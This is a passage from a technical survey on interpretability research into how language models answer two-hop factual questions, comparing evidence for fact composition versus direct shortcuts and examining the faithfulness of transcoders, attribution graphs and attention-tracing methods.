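Inferring that the bridge is absent because a decoder cannot find it is also risky. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with Patchscopes and an intervention, but Patchscopes can miss even an entity that the prompt names. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) applied Patchscopes to the layers that were enough to recall a single fact about a named entity. Patchscopes recovered the entity's full name in only 12.9% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% in Qwen3 8B. The models had recalled the facts correctly,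 so they must have been using information about the entity that Patchscopes could not turn back into a name. A bridge entity could likewise affect a model's answer without being decodable as a name.

### One fact, several sets of layers

The main aim of Hochman and colleagues was to find which layers a model needs in order to recall a fact. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and searched for the layers that have to process the name:

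1. Find the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. To test a layer, copy the state at the name from that layer into all later ones and check that the model still answers "German".
2. Skip as many of the layers up to that point as possible. Each skipped layer receives the state from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so it cannot supply the right answer.
3. Repeat the search without the limit from step 1, so that the set of layers can end anywhere in the model.

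The limit in step 1 averaged layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. In step 3, the search found another working set of layers for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative sets were longer and ended much later, at layers 13.9 and 18.1 on average. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one set could be combined with the later part of the other.

An alternative set of layers still starts from Merkel and arrives at a fact about her, so it is not a two-hop shortcut. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the models use the deeper layers when no one intervenes. But if models have spare routes for a single fact, it would not be surprising to find both composition and a shortcut for a chain of two. Disabling one route may then reveal little about how much the model normally uses it.

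### Measuring the share that passes through the bridge

The claim that direct associations contribute substantially to the model's answers needs to be quantified. One way is to change the city in the question and measure how much of the effect on the answer passes through the bridge features.

Let $d(c, b)$ be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" when the prompt names city $c$ and the bridge features have the values they normally take for state $b$. The total effect of swapping Dallas for Oakland is

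$$TE = d(\text{Dallas}, \text{Texas}) - d(\text{Oakland}, \text{California})$$

The researcher then makes the same swap but holds the bridge features at their values from the Dallas prompt, with the Texas features on and the California features off. Whatever effect is left must have come by another route:

$$DE = d(\text{Dallas}, \text{Texas}) - d(\text{Oakland}, \text{Texas})$$

The bridge-mediated share is the proportion of the total effect that disappears:

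$$S = \frac{TE - DE}{TE}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $d$ is 6 on the Dallas prompt and −6 on the Oakland prompt, so $TE = 12$. With Oakland in the prompt and the bridge features held at Texas, $d$ is 2, so $DE = 6 - 2 = 4$. Then $S = 8/12$, so two-thirds of the effect passes through the bridge and one-third bypasses it.

The share $S$ does not measure any guess the model makes from the relation alone, because both prompts have the same relation. If "capital" favoured Sacramento by 1 in every run, the three values of $d$ would be 5, −7 and 1, and $S$ would still be two-thirds. Measuring that guess requires removing the city from the question.

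The result also depends on choosing the right features. If the chosen group misses part of the model's representation of Texas, the missing part counts as direct and $S$ comes out too low. If a feature labelled "Texas" also carries information specific to Dallas, $S$ comes out too high.

The features must also stay at values they take on real prompts. With the invented numbers, putting California features into the Dallas prompt would change $d$ from 6 to −2, and the model would answer "Sacramento". If $S$ were one-third, $d$ would fall to 2 and the answer would still be "Austin". So when the two prompts mirror each other and the effects add, a swap at normal values changes the answer only if more than half of the effect passes through the bridge. The swap by Hanna and colleagues used multipliers far outside the normal range, so its success does not show that $S$ exceeds one-half.

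### Why removing a route understates it

Many experiments estimate a route's contribution by removing it and measuring how far the answer's score falls. This underestimates the contribution when other parts of the model can make up for the loss.

Hochman and colleagues point to two earlier findings of this kind. Some models have backup heads, which do the same job as the main attention heads but become active only when someone disrupts those. In the so-called hydra effect, removing one component causes others to compensate. Suppose that the Texas features normally add 4 to $d$, but that when they are missing, later layers read "Dallas" again and recover 3 of it. Removing the features then lowers $d$ by only 1, a quarter of what they normally contribute. (The share $S$ has a similar weakness, since later layers might work out California from "Oakland" while the researcher holds the bridge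 features at Texas.)

Saturation causes the same error even without any backup. If the "say Austin" features can add at most 6 to the logit, and the Texas route and the direct route each supply 5, the two together add only 6. Removing either route then lowers the logit by 1, while removing both lowers it by 6. Testing one route at a time therefore makes both look unimportant, although together they supply the full 6.

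The swap handles this case better. Suppose Sacramento has two equally strong routes with the same limit. With Oakland in the prompt and the bridge features held at Texas, each capital gets 5, so $d = 0$. Then $TE = 12$, $DE = 6$ and $S = 1/2$, which is correct for two equal routes.

Effects can also look negligible when probabilities are near 100%. Suppose that switching off a group of neurons lowers the probability of "Austin" from 97% to 94%. This halves the odds, from about 32 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Several groups with effects of that size could matter a great deal together.

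The same errors can affect the removal of a direct path. If "Austin" survives it, that doesn't prove that the shortcut normally contributes nothing.

### Coexistence does not refute composition

Defenders of the composition view can accept nearly all of this. Lindsey and colleagues had already reported both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so finding the shortcut again in Gemma doesn't contradict their results.

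They can also point to answers that a memorised link could not produce. When the researchers swapped Claude's Texas features for California ones and got "Sacramento", the prompt still said "Dallas", so any link from Dallas to Austin still favoured "Austin". Features for places that are not US states also changed the answer, although some had to be applied more strongly. The model must therefore have some more general way of getting from a place to its capital.

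This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the bridge is never used, but it requires only that $S$ be above zero. The claim that the answer normally depends on Texas requires much more. Direct paths in a graph are also not enough to establish the shortcut view, because they show only that $S$ is below one.

The difference matters for model editing. In the invented example, if an edit moved Dallas to California and changed the bridge features to match, a model with $S$ at two-thirds would switch to "Sacramento". A model with $S$ at one-third would still answer "Austin", even though it had composed the two facts correctly.

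## Why an attribution graph may misreport the route

Much of the evidence for direct paths comes from attribution graphs, which describe a replacement model. A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output correctly but compute it through a different sequence of steps than the original model does. That matters here because composition and a shortcut differ only in their steps.

### A two-step circuit that turns into one step

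*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, demonstrates the problem in a model small enough to write out in full. The model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It has to compute $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$, which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know the true circuit. The first MLP has four neurons:

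$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The second MLP has a single neuron, which reads the first four:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, then $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ add up to 1 and $i$ is 0. The inputs affect $i$ only through these four values, which are the intermediate step, as Texas is in the Dallas question.

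The researchers then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps, and its second-layer features read only the four intermediate values. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, none of its second-layer features became active. It had turned the circuit into a lookup table of eight first-layer features. Four respond to the four inputs whose answer is "true", and each writes both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four respond when one of the pairs matches, and cancel the values that should be zero.

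A simplified version of one such feature is active when $a - b - c + d$ is above 3. This sum is 4 for the example input and at most 2 for every other input. When active, the feature writes $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to the first layer's output and $i = 1$ to the second layer's. A graph built on this transcoder would show the inputs producing $i$ directly, with no edge from $e$ or $h$ to $i$. But in the real model, cutting the connection between the two layers destroys the answer.

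### Why training favours the rewrite

The cause is the sparsity penalty. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature costs

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a\right)$$

where $a$ is its activation, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If each decoder vector has length 1, a feature that writes to $N$ layers has a joined vector of length $\sqrt{N}$. Before the tanh, writing to 16 layers from one feature therefore costs 4 units, while 16 separate features would cost 16. The tanh flattens large values, which makes the extra decoders cheaper still. Some cross-layer transcoders simply limit how many features can be active, and then extra decoders cost nothing at all.

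A shallow circuit usually needs many more units than a deep one, but this doesn't rule out lookup tables, because the sparsity penalty applies to the features active on each input, not to the total number of features. Once a first-layer feature is active, writing to later layers adds almost no penalty.

Suppose that Gemma computes Texas from Dallas in its early layers, and that a later MLP uses Texas to make "Austin" more likely. A cross-layer transcoder already needs a Dallas feature, and it can give that feature a decoder for the later layer that reproduces the later MLP's output without a Texas feature. The graph then shows a direct edge from Dallas to "Austin", even though the model itself goes through Texas.

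The rewrite can also be partial. In the invented example from the first section, Texas contributed 2.0 to the "say Austin" feature and Dallas contributed 0.8 directly. If the transcoder's Dallas feature absorbed a quarter of Texas's contribution, the graph would show 1.5 for Texas and 1.3 for Dallas, and the two routes would look almost equal.

This bias favors direct routes, so it casts more doubt on evidence for shortcuts than on evidence for composition. Lindsey and colleagues found Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, as Birardi and Paulo did in Gemma. The Texas step appeared even though training rewarded leaving it out. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" in the Claude graph is weaker evidence, because the same incentive would produce such an edge.

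Ameisen and colleagues had already seen something similar with a city and its country. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. They write that if the original model does the same, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

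### The disagreement in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the researchers could only look for signs of the bias they had found in the toy model. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The per-layer transcoders had about the same number of active features in every layer, but in the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many as later layers.

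One comparison on Gemma 2 2B used a few dozen prompts to test the cross-layer transcoder that Hanna and Piotrowski provide against the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. It measured how much of the support for the top answer came from each layer's features. The running total rose steadily through the model with the per-layer transcoders, but with the cross-layer transcoder nearly all of the support came from the first two layers. Different teams trained the two sets, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is very large.

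The researchers also traced one prompt from the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma continues with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. In the cross-layer graph, the "sell" features connect mostly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that Gemma uses general grammar plus some memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation.

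To test whether the verb features were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Steering the features at −0.7 times their normal activation changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder. This is decent evidence that the cross-layer transcoder misses something Gemma can use, though the researchers accept that its account might be right in this case and the per-layer features spurious.

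### What critics said

A reader of an earlier write-up asked for inputs on which the replacement and the original give different outputs. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The simplified lookup features above do fail this way. When $a = 1.4$, $b = -1.4$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives $e = 1.8$ and so $i = 0.8$. In the lookup table, no combination of signs that stands for "true" gives a sum above 2.8, so none of the "true" features is active and $i$ stays at 0.

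The researchers liked the test but thought faithfulness required more than passing it. If one program multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the method taught in school, both can get every answer right, but a description of one would be wrong for the other. For the Dallas question the two standards partly overlap, because composition and a shortcut predict different answers when the bridge entity is changed.

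Another reader noted that one layer can compute the toy function and asked whether it matters if the transcoder does so. The researchers replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original solved the task, and the original used two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers said this was their point, since the training objective encourages the transcoder to miss such features, and that they were working on more cases.

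The proposed fix is to penalize each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. A reader who had tried this on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 commented that it made little difference to how active features were spread across the layers. The square-root penalty may therefore be only part of the explanation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer independent support, which they call preliminary, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93.

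### Per-layer transcoders can memorise too

Switching to per-layer transcoders does not solve the whole problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studies a model with only one layer, which computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two neurons per input are enough:

$$|x_j| = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ as a whole and writes the whole answer:

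$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original model processes $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model has not. The transcoder memorises it because activating one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating three. Memorisation requires both the repetition and the sparsity penalty, and depends on their product.

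With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, this feature gives exactly the right answer for $p$. But if the first input drops to 0.9, the original outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$ on the first three dimensions, while the memorised feature outputs $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ because the transcoder has made each output depend on all three inputs.

Olah's suggested remedy uses this difference. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, penalising any mismatch between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's removed the memorised feature, but left some of the other features slightly distorted. Olah presents this with low confidence, and notes that a real model's Jacobian probably contains noise that a transcoder should not copy.

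Ordinary training text contains many repeated phrases, so a transcoder for Gemma has many opportunities to memorise in this way. But a per-layer transcoder is less likely to lose the Texas step entirely, because it has to match the model's state again after every layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used Jacobians to test real per-layer transcoders. Across 13 of them, many features were each a near-copy of a single neuron, and in late layers these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity or more. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron copies alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained with a different random seed, most of the features that reappeared were neuron copies.

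The neuron copies are rare in early layers, where Gemma's first Texas features appear. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not examine those features, and their Jacobian test covers only small changes, not steering. But a feature can respond reliably to Texas and still poorly reflect how the layer computes its output.

### What goes missing from the graph

The error nodes make a graph look more complete than it is. Ameisen and colleagues ran their best replacement for a small 18-layer model without error correction, and its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of a set of test prompts. Adding the errors back makes the match exact, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for a single prompt, because the errors are specific to that prompt.

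In the worst cases, little of the graph can be interpreted. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. In a Dallas graph, an error node that makes "Austin" more likely could contain part of the Texas step, part of a direct association, or neither.

Pruning discards more, and it favours routes that pass through a few strong features. On one acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave 0.87. As an invented example, suppose that four Texas features each add 0.5 to the logit of "Austin", and that 100 weak direct associations each add 0.02. Both routes add 2.0. If the researcher keeps the nodes responsible for 40% of the influence, as Patel and colleagues did for their capitals prompts, only Texas features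 remain. The lack of a direct path in a heavily pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use one.

### Why attention moved the information

An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can miss the most important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph correctly traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked that word.

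For the Dallas question, the omission could make composition look like a shortcut. If Texas features helped determine where an attention head looked or how strongly, and the head then copied information from "Dallas", the graph would contain an edge to "Austin" from Dallas but none from Texas.

Anthropic's response came in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly a head at one position (the query) reads from another (the key). The score multiplies the residual streams at the two positions, so if each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

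$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \cdots$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the feature activations at the query and the key, $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions, $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights, and the dots stand for bias and error terms. The largest terms come from the pairs of features that made the head attend to the key. A second calculation, called head loadings, measures how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

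Head loadings are hard to compute when two features are many layers apart, because the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which decompose the residual stream after each layer into a sum of features, so every edge spans one layer. However, steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an edge may apply only to the prompt being analyzed.

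In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads respond to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed those features from the heads' input, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave generic aunts' names instead.

Asking whether a banana is yellow is closer to two-hop recall, because the model might first recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Kamath and colleagues expected to find these two steps but saw no clear evidence of them. Instead, some attention heads attended more strongly when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Changing the colour features that these heads read flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model apparently did not need to recall the banana's colour as a separate step, and a graph with frozen attention could not have revealed that attention heads did the matching.

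The method does not yet explain why a head ignored all the other positions, and error nodes still blocked some traces.

For small open models, the main development is from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University that replaces attention as well as the MLPs, using a method called Lorsa. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, designed Lorsa to split an attention layer into many simpler components, because a head may mix several behaviours or share one behaviour with other heads. Anthropic had tried replacing attention layers earlier, and an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls the results "somewhat messy".

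Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas graph. Attention components appear as triangles beside the usual features. Selecting a triangle shows the individual features, and the pairs of query and key features, that most influenced where that component attended. A reader can therefore check whether Texas features influence what the model reads from "Dallas", which the older graphs could not show. But the attention components are a trained substitute for the model's own attention, so the doubts about faithfulness now apply to attention too.

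Other approaches change or avoid the replacement. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. In one comparison, five heads did what had taken more than forty, but the result applies to the retrained model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces ACC++, which finds the signals behind each head's attention from a single run of the original model, with no replacement or patching.

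### Checks that partly confirm themselves

Steering is supposed to catch these errors, but constrained patching confirms direct edges almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several layer ranges and kept the one with the largest effect. They held attention fixed during steering, so the test, like the graph, misses effects that come from changes in attention.

Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, though part of that agreement is automatic. A harder test disturbs the original model and the replacement model in the same way and compares how their internal states change. One layer later, the changes had a similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. In Gemma, the route from the first Texas features to the answer covers about 20 layers.

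Testing features one by one does not help much either. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed single features from cross-layer transcoders and found that most removals had no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of only about 185 features per circuit had any effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy.

### Neurons and transcoders on the same hundred prompts

Patel and colleagues tested whether the choice of tool changes the graph. They reused the 100 capitals prompts, for which they had found a bridge group in 97 of the transcoder graphs, and built new graphs from Gemma's own neurons. They had GPT-5 mini describe and group the neurons in the same way as before, with separate descriptions for a neuron's positive and negative activity.

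| Average per graph | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 44.6 | 148.1 |
| Placed in a group | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Share placed in a group | 60.2% | 21.6% |

The researchers kept more neurons so that the number in groups would be similar, but some steps still disappeared. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph has a Vermont group and the neuron graph does not. For Wilmington, in Delaware, the neuron graph lacks the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey, which are neighbours and not steps towards the answer. Patel and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 neuron graphs lack the bridge.

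Gemma may represent the Vermont step across several neurons that also respond to other things, so that no single neuron's description mentions Vermont. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an example of this in Gemma 3 4B, where three neurons with mixed meanings were active for the colour red, and transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean representation of red. Alternatively, the transcoder may make Vermont look more distinct than it is in the model. That could explain why Birardi and Paulo had trouble steering Gemma to Vermont's capital, though other explanations are possible.

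The higher share for transcoders does not make them more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added a small trained correction. The resulting models matched the original models' predictions better than transcoder versions did, although the transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs better. Llama's neurons also include a group representing Texas that changes the answer, so a bridge entity can be visible without a transcoder.

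A graph with clear labels can also miss the route. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had shown that language models add along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Of the 1,885 groups the pipeline produced, 65% were labeled as things visible in the prompt, such as particular digits, and 29% as signs that the model was about to output a number. Only 12, or about 1%, were labeled as any step of the arithmetic.

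The labels scored 87% on the test in which a language model matches features to groups. This score measures whether the features in a group belong together, but they can belong together without explaining how the model gets its answer. A group labelled "Texas" probably responds to Texas, but the label does not show that the model uses the group to produce "Austin".

### Results that do not depend on the graph

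None of this undermines the experiments in which the original model changed its answer to a specific new one. When Hanna and colleagues put California features into Gemma and it answered "Sacramento", the transcoder only determined what to change, and Gemma's own later layers produced the capital. The same applies to the book swaps in Gemma and to the two Texas neurons in Llama. The experiments that patched whole hidden states in Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models needed no transcoder. The conclusion that a model can use a bridge entity when it has one therefore doesn't depend on which tool was used to draw the graph. The remaining doubt is that an inserted state might already contain the answer, and the telephone-code puzzles in Gemma 2 27B best guard against that possibility.

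Some of the evidence for shortcuts also comes from model outputs. For example, models still gave some old answers after an edit, and some answers stayed the same when Shi blocked attention to the bridge position. These results have other possible explanations, but a transcoder's bias is not one of them.

Comparisons within a graph are much less reliable, because the choice of transcoder can change whether a direct edge runs from Dallas to "Austin", how large that edge is relative to the path through Texas, and how many steps separate the two. To test a direct edge, the researchers who built the XOR model recommend interrupting the flow of information between layers in the original model. For the Dallas question, that would mean letting the early layers compute Texas, then removing it before the later layers can use it, while leaving the information about Dallas in place. If the direct edge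 is real, part of the support for "Austin" should remain.

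## How often both routes run together

The composition and shortcut views can both be right about the Dallas question. They differ on how often both routes run together across many questions and which route usually contributes more. The many published figures that look relevant measure different things.

### What there is to count

Take a set of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly. A researcher could ask:

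1. On how many does the model represent the bridge entity?
2. On how many does that representation affect the answer?
3. On how many does a direct path also support the answer?
4. On each question, what share of the support passes through the bridge?

Both routes run together on a question when the bridge representation affects the answer and a direct path also supports it. The average bridge-mediated share $S$ does not show how often this happens. If $S$ averages one-half over 100 questions, the model might use both routes equally on every question, or it might use only composition on 50 questions and only a shortcut on the other 50, in which case the routes never run together.

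The results of Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models usually use one route or the other on a given question, because most correct answers showed either a clear trace of the bridge or very little (79% in Llama 3 8B). But this percentage combines the two groups and includes tasks such as arithmetic and translation. A clear trace of the bridge also doesn't rule out a direct path on the same question.

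Many papers report a simpler measure, how often a model answers the two-hop question correctly when it can recall both facts. On the MQuAKE questions in *Layer-Order Inversion*, Llama 3 8B could recall both facts for 1,029 two-hop questions and answered 609 of them (59%) correctly. GPT-J answered 233 of 531 (44%) correctly. Such figures don't show which route a model used unless researchers have first removed the shortcuts.

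### Questions without shortcuts

Biran and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing. For Llama 3 8B, this removed about 13% of their 82,020 questions. The filter detects guessing, but not whether the head and the answer appeared together in the training text.

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning") to deal with both problems:

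1. They chose well-known facts that people rarely combine in writing, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of a Nobel Prize in that year. They left out cases in which another simple fact links the head to the answer. For example, the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, but she was also born there.
2. They left out heads whose names give away the bridge, such as the University of Washington for the United States. For questions about a person's or university's country, they dropped any case in which GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku could guess the country from the name alone.
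3. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora, and dropped every question whose head and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names.
4. For each model, they then excluded questions that it answered correctly without the head or without the whole first fact. They also excluded answers in which the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge before the answer.

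The dataset has 7,232 questions. The score is latent composability, calculated on the questions that remain for a given model:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{questions with both single facts and the two-hop answer right}}{\text{questions with both single facts right}}$$

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best, both large and proprietary, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.4% and GPT-4o at 7.6%. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, so it could combine the facts but rarely did so latently.

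Scores varied greatly with the type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of someone's country of birth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. Years are the bridge in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and countries in only 166, so the overall score mostly reflects how badly models do with years.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models may do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together or already combined. They also applied Patchscopes to the open model Mistral 7B and decoded the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The bridge in the Dallas question is a US state, which is presumably more like a country than a year in this respect.

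The strictest check used OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the head and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the single facts first. So a fairly small open model can compose facts it learned in ordinary training, but it did so on only about 12% of these questions.

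Yang and colleagues made a second dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but no precautions against shortcuts, and the average score on it was about three times as high. If composition worked equally often on both datasets, it would account for only about a third of the correct answers on the second. The real proportion could be higher, because entities that often appear together are usually famous, and models may compose facts about famous entities more easily. The scoring of the second dataset was also looser, since it accepted guesses and answers in which the model had already written down the bridge.

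Step 3 of this method would remove the Dallas question because Dallas and Austin appear together in a great many documents. For 85% of the questions in an older dataset about celebrities, the head and the answer also appeared together in a single public corpus. These included all 468 questions that asked for the capital of a celebrity's country. The capital questions that researchers have studied most closely inside models are therefore among the hardest to free of shortcuts.

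Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used a looser filter in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains from 30 relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. They also removed chains in which one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. Three large open models (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 37 to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory, although they knew each individual fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered all the two-hop questions correctly.

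The figures of 37 to 64% are far above the overall SOCRATES scores, but the questions are different and the models are newer. The filter also does not rule out memorised links. One example question is what year the director of *Jaws* was born, and a web page about the film could easily mention Steven Spielberg's birth year.

### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out memorised links by making up the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No existing text links Russ to Showing, and the two facts always appeared in separate training documents.

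There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to encourage composition. The other 243 were used for testing. All four models learned the single facts and could usually chain them when they wrote out their reasoning, but without written reasoning their accuracy stayed at chance. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B assigned the correct answers no higher probability than answers shuffled between questions.

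Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B, and neither worked. In one, they trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the model would store them in a usable order. In the other, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. Accuracy rose above chance when they put both facts in the same training document, but this is poor evidence of composition, since the model could then have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

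They got a different result when only one of the facts was invented. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and then asked it who created her favourite programming language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions.

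Some of that 20% is probably guesswork. Shi reran the test with 1,380 questions and also measured accuracy before fine-tuning, when the model could not have known anything about the people. Llama 3 8B got 8% right, and fine-tuning raised this to 17%. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 9% to 11%.

Shi's own training method gives much stronger evidence. It trains the model to represent the bridge at the phrase describing it ("Nadia's favourite programming language") as it represents "Scala" in an ordinary sentence. Although training included no two-hop questions, accuracy on them rose to 49% in Llama 3 8B and 41% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models scored about 66% when the question named the real entity. Guessing cannot explain such a large rise, and no text linked the fictional people to the answers, so the models must have used the bridge.

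This shows that models of this size can compose, but not that they usually do so with familiar facts. A model could answer the question about Nadia correctly only by composing or guessing. For Dallas, it can also use a direct association, which could supply most of the support for "Austin" even if the model composes well.

The failures don't show that composition is rare, either. Shi's patching experiments suggest that fine-tuning can store a fact in a form the second hop cannot use, and facts learned in ordinary training may have this problem less. But *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports failures that missing knowledge doesn't explain. It tested questions such as the birthday of someone's friend, with 100,000 individuals as possible bridges. For a held-out group of people, models mostly failed even when they could name the friend and give the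 friend's birthday separately.

### Changing the head entity

To look for shortcuts in familiar facts, Shi tested Qwen2.5-7B on 203 two-hop questions built from MQuAKE facts, after checking that the model could recall both facts in each. It answered 75% correctly. Shi then replaced the head entity with one that has a different bridge, as one might replace Dallas with Oakland. The model still gave the original answer on about 16 of the 203 questions (7.9%).

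An answer that stays the same when the head changes probably comes from the relation alone, such as a guess at a famous capital. Leaving out questions with such answers lowered the model's accuracy only from 75% to 74%, so these guesses explain few of its correct answers. The true number of guesses may be even lower, because different bridges can share an answer, as France and Germany do when the question asks for a continent.

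However, the test can't detect memorised links, so the 7.9% doesn't estimate how often the model uses shortcuts in general. If the model had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin and another from Oakland to Sacramento, changing the city would change the answer, just as it would under composition.

### Turning the answer into the bridge

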